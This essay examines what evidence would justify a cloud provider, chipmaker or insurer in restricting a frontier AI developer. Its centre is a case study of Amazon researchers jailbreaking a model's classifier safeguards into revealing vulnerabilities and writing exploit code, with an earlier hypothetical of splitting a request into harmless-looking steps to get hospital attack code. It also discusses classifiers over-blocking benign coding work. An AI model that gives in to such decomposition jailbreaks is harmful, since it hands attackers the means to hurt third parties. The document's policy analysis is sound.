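# What evidence would justify a cloud provider, chipmaker or insurer in restricting an AI developer

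## The companies that can restrict an AI developer, and the warnings they receive

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Most depend on other companies, renting computing power from cloud providers, buying chips from chipmakers and taking out cover from insurers. Each of these suppliers can make a developer's work harder by withholding its product, and a large cloud provider may be able to stop that work.

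Suppliers also receive warnings. A government institute that tests models, a security researcher or one of the developer's own employees may tell the company whose machines run a model that the model is dangerous. The supplier can then carry on, ask questions or cut the developer off. Acting on a mistaken warning damages a customer's business and interrupts everyone who relies on the model, but ignoring a correct one may allow far greater harm.

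### What a developer buys from others

Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, run in parallel on specialised chips that have to sit close together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than chip prices had fallen. Most developers cannot sensibly build their own data centres at that scale, so they rent computing power from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and a few others.

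A developer still needs computing power after training, because the finished model has to run somewhere each time a customer uses it. Cloud companies also host other developers' models and sell access to them, so the same company can both supply a developer's computing power and sell its product. Often it is an investor too. Heim and colleagues point to the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, and warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. A supplier that profits from a developer's growth has a reason to play down a warning about it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models, which gives them a reason to believe warnings about competitors too readily.

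A chipmaker has less control over an AI developer than a cloud provider does. Egan and Heim stress, in their comparison of cloud access with chip exports, that a cloud provider can reduce or end access at any moment, whereas a chipmaker cannot recall a chip it has sold or control what the buyer does with it. The chipmaker can still withhold the next delivery or attach conditions to a sale. Nvidia used such a condition in late 2026, when it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

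A developer depends even less on its insurer. An insurer agrees, for a premium, to pay for certain losses, such as claims by people whom a product has harmed. It cannot shut off a developer's systems, but it can raise the premium, exclude some losses from the policy or decline to renew. A developer that loses cover bears the risk itself and may also lose business customers that require their vendors to be insured.

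These restrictions would affect some developers more than others. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so an outside cloud provider has little to withhold from them. Anthropic rents from both Amazon and Google, and could presumably move some of its work to one if the other refused to serve it.

### Findings, restrictions and the two kinds of error

Suppose a security firm emails a cloud provider about a model the provider hosts. The firm has discovered a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If a user breaks a request into a dozen harmless-looking steps, the model writes code to attack a hospital's records system. The email, with its logs attached, is a finding, which is a claim by someone outside the developer's management, with evidence, that a model or the developer's conduct is dangerous. An engineer at the developer who disclosed that her managers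 had skipped a safety test would also be making a finding.

A restriction is any step a supplier takes to limit a developer, from demanding information to ending the contract. Taking the model off sale for three days would fall somewhere in between. The evidence threshold is how strong the evidence must be to justify a given restriction, and it can differ from one restriction to another. The provider might ask the developer for an explanation based on the email alone, but wait to end the contract until two laboratories had reproduced the result.

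A certifier is a body that confirms a finding is authentic, repeatable and as serious as claimed. For example, a government institute would act as one if it ran the security firm's prompts itself and watched the code work against a copy of the records system.

The provider can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that was not real, or a withdrawal based on such a warning. For example, the provider might withdraw a model, and engineers might then discover that the attack code never ran. A miss is a real danger that no one acted on, as when a warning email sits in an inbox until somebody uses the code to attack a hospital.

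### What a cloud provider can do, and what it can see

Heim and colleagues give the most detailed account of a cloud provider's powers. They describe four capacities of "compute providers", a term that also includes companies with large data centres for their own use.

Security means guarding the buildings, machines and networks so that nobody can steal or disrupt a model. Record keeping means noting who uses how much computing power, which providers already do for billing. Verification means checking that a customer is who it claims to be and that the work on the machines matches what the customer has reported. Enforcement is the power to limit or refuse access. Short of refusing access entirely, a provider can slow a customer down, turn off one job or hold back resources while it investigates, as a bank holds a suspicious payment.

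In 2024, cloud providers could cut off a developer more easily than they could check a warning about it. According to the paper, they could probably tell a large training run from other work and estimate how much computing power it used. They could not tell what data had gone into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without reading the customer's code and data. Providers promise not to do that unless they need to keep their systems working or meet a legal demand. Closing a customer's account was easy and common, but shutting down only one dangerous model on rented machines was difficult because it too would have required reading the customer's code and data.

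This has two qualifications. First, some chips have secure areas that might one day let a developer prove a fact about its work, such as that it ran a given test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues regard the technique as promising but unproven in production. Second, their analysis leaves out services that offer ready-made models. A provider that hosts a finished model as a product can presumably withdraw that one model, and it can try the reported jailbreak itself, as any customer could.

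The larger difference between their scheme and the present problem is who makes the rules. They model the scheme on airlines, which deny boarding for violations that regulations specify, and banks, which follow international standards against money laundering. Similarly, a cloud provider would refuse computing power to a developer that lacked a required licence or had failed to notify the government of a large training run. The paper does allow providers to write safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce them without a regulator. But it finds that halting a training run or a deployment in response to safety violations would require new legal authority for the US government, formal rules on when a developer may have computing power at a given scale, a channel between providers and regulators, and an appeals process.

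Where those things are missing, a supplier that acts on a warning must also do the regulator's work. It must decide how much danger is too much and weigh evidence that it often cannot inspect.

### Orders, breaches and bare warnings

Some restrictions require no such judgement from the supplier, because the government orders them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that on 12 June 2026, after Amazon had reported a problem with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos. Anthropic halted access to both models that day and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A supplier that receives such an order obeys it or contests it in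 court. Chipmakers are used to government restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List. American exporters such as Nvidia therefore need a licence to supply them, and do not have to judge for themselves how dangerous Megaspeed is.

Another familiar case is a breach of the supplier's own terms, such as when a developer stops paying or uses rented machines to attack other people's computers. The supplier has to establish what happened, and the contract then sets out what it may do in response.

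The decision is hard when a credible outsider warns that a model is dangerous, but no official has required the supplier to act and the supplier cannot identify a contract term that the developer has broken. If the contract has a broad clause against harmful use, the supplier could treat almost any warning as an alleged breach. That might give it contractual grounds to act, but it would still need to determine whether the warning was true and whether the danger was grave enough to justify cutting the developer off.

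### No law found that obliges a supplier to act

A statute could specify which warnings suppliers should act on, but none from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compared nine frameworks for frontier AI as of June 2026, including six US state bills and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The table lists the main statutes and the one earlier bill that would have applied to suppliers.

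| Measure | Status | Who bears duties | Where incident reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Developers, operators of computing clusters, auditors | The authorities, within 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Developers | The authorities, within 72 hours |
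| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by mid-2026 | Developers, outside evaluators | The authorities, within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life |
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | Developers, with light duties for firms that retrain a model | The authorities, within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

Only SB 1047 would have imposed duties on cloud providers. It would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers and exercise some control over the models trained on their machines. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the newer state bills that CSIS examined do not cover these operators. CSIS reports that European legislators, even those who wanted the strictest rules, never considered imposing duties on compute providers.

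Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models, but would not require them to get government approval or fix any problems found. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would go furthest, letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this as the only way any federal actor could restrict a model on those grounds. Cloud providers are not federal actors, so the clause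 would neither forbid them to act on a warning nor specify when they should. Trahan was still revising the bill at the start of December.

The clearest sign that lawmakers and developers expect warnings to go to the government is the draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, and only that department could ask a judge to halt the model. The supplier has no part in the procedure that Baker Botts describes. CSIS also describes whistleblower protections as covering employees who inform government authorities, so an employee who took the same documents to a cloud provider might not be able to rely on them.

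Legislators can impose duties on suppliers. Cloud providers already have to detect and report child sexual abuse material, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Both duties depend on a category that an official has defined in advance, either a type of image or a type of customer, and neither requires a company to judge a stranger's claim that a model is dangerous.

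"None" may be too strong. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, and the comparisons of frontier-AI law may have missed a clause that affects suppliers. CSIS also did not set out to survey insurance statutes. Still, the laws written to address catastrophic risk place duties on developers and sometimes evaluators, and the required reports go to government.

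A legal duty would have brought a standard of proof, or at least given courts a reason to develop one. Without such a duty, a supplier has to settle four questions for itself. How sure must it be before it acts, and should it be surer before ending a contract than before asking for an explanation? Must it be sure only that the jailbreak works, or also that it lets an attacker do something that tools already on the market do not? Who has confirmed the problem, apart from the person who reported it? What protects the developer if that person works for a competitor, or if the supplier is itself a competitor?

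## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide about a day after Amazon's chief executive told the US government about a weakness in it. People who know what Amazon's researchers did still disagree about whether what the researchers found was dangerous.

### A public model built on a restricted one

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and at combining several of them into a complete attack. Anthropic considered the first model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. From April 2026, it gave access only to approved organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers found the same flaws. Amazon and Microsoft were in the first group, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest reconstruction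 of the episode.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Amazon sold Fable 5 from the first day on Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, according to AI Radar, a digest of Amazon Web Services (AWS) announcements.

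According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrower ones. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had also told the government the release date several times and met no objection.

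### How the finding reached the government

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak within about two days. It led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from revealing and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that an anonymous source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. If so, Amazon was testing the model partly for the government, and its warning was less spontaneous than it first appeared.

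Accounts also differ on what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did on Thursday 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources, who are familiar with Amazon, say that he mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. They say Jassy did so that day, and stressed that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him, including those from other developers. Axios' sources say instead that Amazon called officials that night to share a report on how its researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Amazon has confirmed neither version. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions.

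Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name the companies or describe what they had found. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story published by Arab News, also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. These calls would be strong evidence if each company had run its own tests, but would add almost nothing if the callers had only heard about Amazon's.

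### The directive of 12 June

On Friday officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. But a company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without further detail, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

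In several calls with officials, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model. "Dario refused," he added in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

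At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, abroad or inside the United States. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export, so the order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

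An export control was an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, which is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The letter left Americans free to use Fable 5. It also barred Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from working on the models, as Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained to Reuters. Attackers everywhere lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic had no way to separate its customers by nationality.

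According to Anthropic, the letter did not specify the government's concern, and the company said that day that it had received only verbal evidence. Six days later, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision. In their letter, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they said they understood the order to rest on a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence might use. They asked what facts supported that, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. They requested a reply by 26 June.

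Neither Amazon's report nor the government's evaluation appears to be public. Most of what is known about the finding comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to minimise it, and from an outside expert who received a copy from Anthropic.

### What Amazon did on its own service

Amazon could have withdrawn Fable 5 from Bedrock on its own initiative, but the record suggests that it did not. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, to comply with the directive. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* confirms it. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

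Amazon cut off access at Anthropic's request, after a government order. The press accounts don't mention Amazon taking any earlier step on its own, such as suspending the model, warning Bedrock customers or giving Anthropic a deadline, though it may have pressed Anthropic privately.

Amazon may have thought the jailbreak serious enough to mention to the Treasury Secretary but not to stop selling the model. It may also have seen little point in acting alone, because Anthropic offered Fable 5 on its own website and through Google and Microsoft. Anyone who wanted to use the jailbreak could have gone elsewhere, and only Anthropic or the government could have cut off access everywhere.

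Because Amazon went to the government, it also didn't have to cite a contract term, defend its reading of the evidence or say how sure it was. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also competes with it. Lutnick signed the order, and Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations. Amazon's warning had a larger effect than anything it could have done through Bedrock.

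### The dispute over the finding

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that the result was dangerous. It said on 12 June that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It warned that a rule requiring recalls over narrow jailbreaks would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she is apparently the only outside expert to have read it. The test code contained flaws already publicly known or planted. She thought Fable 5 had done what defenders need from a model every day, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without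 making the model worse at defence.

Her post denies that this was a guardrail bypass. But in a remark to TechCrunch, reposted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*, she called the method a bypass. She added that models without Fable 5's guardrails often needed no bypass. Her comments to TechCrunch are more careful than her post, because in them she allows that Amazon was right about the safeguard and leaves open only whether bypassing it gave an attacker anything new.

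Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The administration objected instead to her politics, which have no bearing on whether she read the test results correctly. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, relays an Axios report that an official called her a "radical Democrat" and that consulting her may have inflamed the dispute.

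On 14 June security professionals published an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised it, and about 100 people had signed by the next day. They argued that Mythos-class models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order took a strong tool from defenders while attackers kept theirs. The letter is informed testimony about what comparable models could do, but it is weak evidence about what Amazon had found, because Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report.

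In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, which is code showing that an attacker can exploit a flaw. Only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully automated attacks. He also said Amazon was not claiming that Fable 5 could search something as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and list all its security bugs.

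Officials put more weight on how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that there would have been no order if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

This argument has some merit. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, and it considered Fable 5 different because of the safeguards. If a partner gets past those safeguards within two days, officials can reasonably want more than an assurance that this particular jailbreak is harmless. As Kahn points out, the output that helps a defender repair a flaw could also help an attacker find it. But while a developer's complacency is evidence about the developer, it doesn't make a minor jailbreak serious, and the officials have published no evidence that this one was.

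### The models return

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Lutnick credited the negotiations with "significant progress". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers regained access soon after. Fable 5 had been on sale for just over three days before it became unavailable for more than eighteen.

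During the interval, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code demonstrating the exploit.

These tests are the best public evidence on capability gain, which is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do that available tools don't already allow. For the results Amazon demonstrated, the gain was apparently close to zero. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its post does not give the number of attempts or the success rates. Weak models can also match a strong one on easy problems, so their success does not show what Fable 5 would have done on hard ones under the same jailbreak. Anthropic asserts that the technique exposed no ability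 unique to Mythos. Moussouris and Stamos broadly agree, and Amazon has not publicly contradicted them.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the safeguards would work against a new technique. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, which does not appear in Anthropic's post.

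Anthropic admits that the classifier now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it has not said how many more. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this burden falls on ordinary defenders, most of whom will never qualify for access to Mythos.

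The benefit looks smaller still because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the block barely hinders an attacker looking for the vulnerabilities Amazon reported. The new classifier helps only where Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 misses.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both sets are "extraordinarily strong", but that wording comes from Anthropic, not from a published CAISI assessment. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither statement addresses whether Amazon's finding had justified the order. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards seems at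 odds with that finding, although strong safeguards can still have a weakness. Anthropic, Amazon and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### Other reasons for the order

Amazon's finding may have been more an opportunity to impose export controls than the reason for them. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

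The quarrel was over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to join Project Glasswing. Anthropic then disclosed that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that Amazon's finding was the last straw. It also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. This version of events does make Amazon's warning matter less.

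Anonymous sources told Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Actual misuse would have greatly strengthened the case for the order. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Gizmodo thinks Semafor's story was about the Korean company. If so, the suspicion concerned a customer that Anthropic had given access, and no one hostile was known to have used the jailbreak.

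One official gave Axios a further reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another said that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. On this account, officials objected to the model's underlying power, so a better classifier would not have resolved their objection.

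The scope of the order fits that explanation quite well. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations, which already had it with fewer safeguards. Later events fit less well, since Lutnick's department let the public version return once Anthropic had blocked one technique. Perhaps the government had also finished some of its defensive work by then. Others suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this.

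### Whether it was a false alarm

The answer depends on which danger Amazon and the government meant. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, and Anthropic thought the flaw was worth fixing. But if Amazon and the government meant that this gave attackers something new, the public evidence is against that claim.

Officials seem to have had a third claim in mind, that jailbreaks unlocking the model's most destructive abilities were close. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced them of this. A minor flaw can be a sign of more serious ones, and no test on the flaws in Amazon's report could rule those out. Anthropic replied on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That is some reassurance, but outsiders had had little chance to look for one because the model had been offline for most of the time since its launch.

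Amazon's warning could have been sound even if the order was a mistake. If Jassy told Bessent that every frontier model worried him and gave Fable 5 as an example, he never claimed that it was uniquely dangerous, and the government drew that conclusion itself. If Amazon instead presented the jailbreak as a national security threat particular to Mythos, as Axios' sources say, the later tests count against Amazon as well as the government.

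Giving the same tasks to models already on the market could have narrowed the disagreement before anyone lost access. The check was evidently quick, because Anthropic reported a first result on the evening of the order. Officials had heard the argument from Anthropic that afternoon and were not persuaded, which is understandable because it came from the developer. CAISI, which already had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models, could have repeated the comparison independently. The members of Congress wanted to know, among other things, whether anyone in government did so before Lutnick signed the letter. Amazon may have had some of these results from the start, because its researchers, according to Moussouris, had run their tests on Opus as well as on Fable 5 and Mythos.

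## What each supplier may do, and what it risks by doing it

Amazon did not need a government order to stop doing business with Anthropic. AWS's standard customer agreement (2026), last updated eleven days before the export-control directive, allows Amazon to suspend a customer immediately over a security risk and to end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. Microsoft and Google reserve similar but narrower powers.

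These standard terms are only a rough guide to a frontier developer's position. Any separately signed agreement overrides Google's terms, and a company that rents hundreds of thousands of chips will normally have one. Such agreements are mostly confidential, but a developer that has committed to years of spending has presumably negotiated more protection than a start-up that accepted the standard terms.

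### Cloud contracts, from questions to termination

A provider can always ask a developer about a warning, but it may need a contractual right to check the answer. Google Cloud (2025) reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates suspected violations of its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do. AWS makes the usual promise not to look at customers' content. If a whistleblower told both companies that a developer had skipped a safety test, Google could perhaps check the developer's applications and data, provided that skipping the test would violate its policy. AWS would probably have to rely on what the whistleblower or the developer told it.

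The standard terms differ more on suspension. The Microsoft column combines the company's 2019 Online Subscription Agreement with the acceptable use policy in a February 2025 copy of its Product Terms.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | A security risk to anyone, possible liability, or a material breach | A violation of the use policy or other terms | A violation of the use policy or other restrictions, or a need to protect the service or its customers |
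| Warning | Notice, with immediate effect | Notice, unless the need is urgent | 24 hours to correct a use-policy violation, none on other grounds |
| Extent | Any part or all of the service | The minimum necessary part | Any part or all of the service |
| Termination after suspension | At once if the problem cannot be fixed, otherwise after 30 days | After 60 days | Under the general rules on breach |

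AWS has the broadest clause, which lets it suspend a customer if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the customer's use of its services poses a security risk to "any third party", such as a hospital that has never dealt with Amazon. AWS need not show that the developer has broken any rule. The clause also doesn't restrict where the evidence comes from, so an outsider's finding could be enough if AWS had good reason to believe it. AWS would struggle to defend a suspension based on an unchecked email, but it would be in a much better position if its own engineers had reproduced the reported jailbreak.

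But the clause doesn't specify how large the risk must be. Every general-purpose model can help an attacker a little, so a literal reading would let AWS suspend any developer it liked. The word "reasonably" is the main limit, and it is uncertain how a court would apply it to an AI model. The clause also concerns what a customer does with the service. A developer that offers a jailbroken model to the public is plainly using the service in a way that may endanger others, but this is harder to argue when the model is still in training and no outsider can use it.

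Microsoft's subscription agreement has no clause like AWS's for dangers to the public, so Microsoft needs evidence of misuse where AWS needs only evidence of risk. The agreement permits suspension mainly for broken rules. The use policy in Microsoft's Product Terms prohibits conduct such as breaking into other people's systems or distributing malware, including by people who reach Microsoft's services through a customer. Someone who used a developer's model to attack a hospital would therefore violate the policy, but a researcher's proof that the model could write the attack code would not show that anyone had used it that way.

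Another Microsoft clause requires less evidence. It lets Microsoft limit access if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that a customer's use of its generative AI services, or the services' output, violates its policies. But the clause is aimed at businesses that build on models Microsoft hosts, and gives Microsoft no obvious power over the company that made the model.

Google has a good textual argument that it can suspend a customer immediately for violating its use policy, even though one clause gives the customer 24 hours to correct the violation. The next clause allows immediate suspension for breach of a separate list of restrictions, and one of those restrictions forbids using the services in violation of the use policy. A court might read the second clause narrowly to preserve the 24 hours. Google can also suspend for safety without a breach, but this power is narrower than Amazon's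 because Google can use it only to protect its services, its customers and their users, and not the general public. Google Cloud's log of changes, in a copy from August 2026, lists no revision of the suspension section after October 2025.

Microsoft may find it hard to keep its promise to suspend only the minimum necessary part, because Heim and colleagues expected that shutting down a single model on rented machines would be difficult. If Microsoft shut down a developer's whole account because of one model, the developer could argue that the suspension went too far.

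Termination is the harshest step, but it can be easier to justify than suspension because AWS can end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. An older copy of Google Cloud's terms gives Google the same right for its main cloud services and gives customers 30 days to cure a breach. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to online terms, found that Google added an exception to the cure period in September 2026 that lets it terminate at once if it reasonably determines that a breach is incurable. Microsoft's termination section doesn't give it a general right to end an ordinary paid subscription early.

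AWS may also terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be orders. If officials had made a request to Amazon like the one they made to Anthropic on 12 June, the standard terms would have allowed Amazon to close a customer's account without a directive from the Commerce Department. But officials may not use such requests to coerce companies into punishing someone else's speech, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association.

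On Bedrock, AWS also has obligations to the businesses that use Anthropic's models. It tells them it will normally give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a material function of a service, except in emergencies. Whether one model among many counts as a material function is debatable. If it does, AWS would want evidence of an emergency before withdrawing the model overnight, and both the developer and Bedrock customers could dispute that evidence.

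### Two suspensions: Parler and Railway

The best-known court test came after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. AWS told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that it would suspend its account the following night. AWS said that over the preceding weeks it had sent Parler more than 100 examples of posts encouraging violence. Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to restore its service and argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach.

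Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service. The agreement then in force allowed AWS to terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and Parler had not denied that it was in breach. At that stage, she also rejected Parler's claim that AWS had unlawfully interfered with its business, because the evidence suggested that AWS was responding to the breach. Parler was back online with another host about a month later.

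The current AWS terms are slightly more favorable to customers. AWS must now wait 30 days after a suspension before terminating for cause, unless the problem cannot be fixed. This would have made little difference to Parler, because the suspension would still have taken it offline from the first day.

*Parler v. AWS* helps a provider that has specific evidence that its customer does not contest, but much less with a disputed jailbreak. Anyone could read the posts on Parler and see what they urged, whereas Anthropic and Amazon could look at the same test results and disagree about whether they showed any danger. The ruling was also a preliminary one on a request for emergency relief, so the court never held a trial on whether AWS had judged the risk correctly.

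On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended the production account of Railway, which runs software for other companies. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway has over three million users, with around 10 million services, APIs and databases. Railway complained that it had no warning, according to TechRadar. InfoQ (2026) reports that Railway attributed the suspension to an automated action that affected many accounts, and that Google had not publicly explained it.

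Google restored Railway's account within seven minutes of the company's emergency request, webhosting.today (2026) reports, but Railway needed the rest of the night to bring its services back. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) puts the outage at about eight hours. Railway's machines at AWS and in its own data centres kept running, but customers could not reach them because the network depended on components at Google, and stored routes to the other machines expired one after another.

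A provider that plans a brief precautionary suspension should expect a longer interruption than it intends. According to Google Cloud's guidance, suspending a project shuts down its workloads, and restarting them takes time even after the provider admits a mistake. The suspension can also disrupt work the provider didn't mean to interrupt. A frontier developer that uses several clouds might suffer less than Railway, but only if each part of its system can run without the others.

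Google's suspension of Railway shows what happens when nobody checks the reason for a restriction before imposing it. One call to Railway would probably have prevented the outage. The suspension was not a response to an outsider's finding, so it cannot show how reliable such findings are.

### Chipmakers control the next delivery

A chipmaker can first ask the developer questions, then delay an order, then refuse new ones. It can do little about chips it has already sold. Nvidia, for example, said publicly in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

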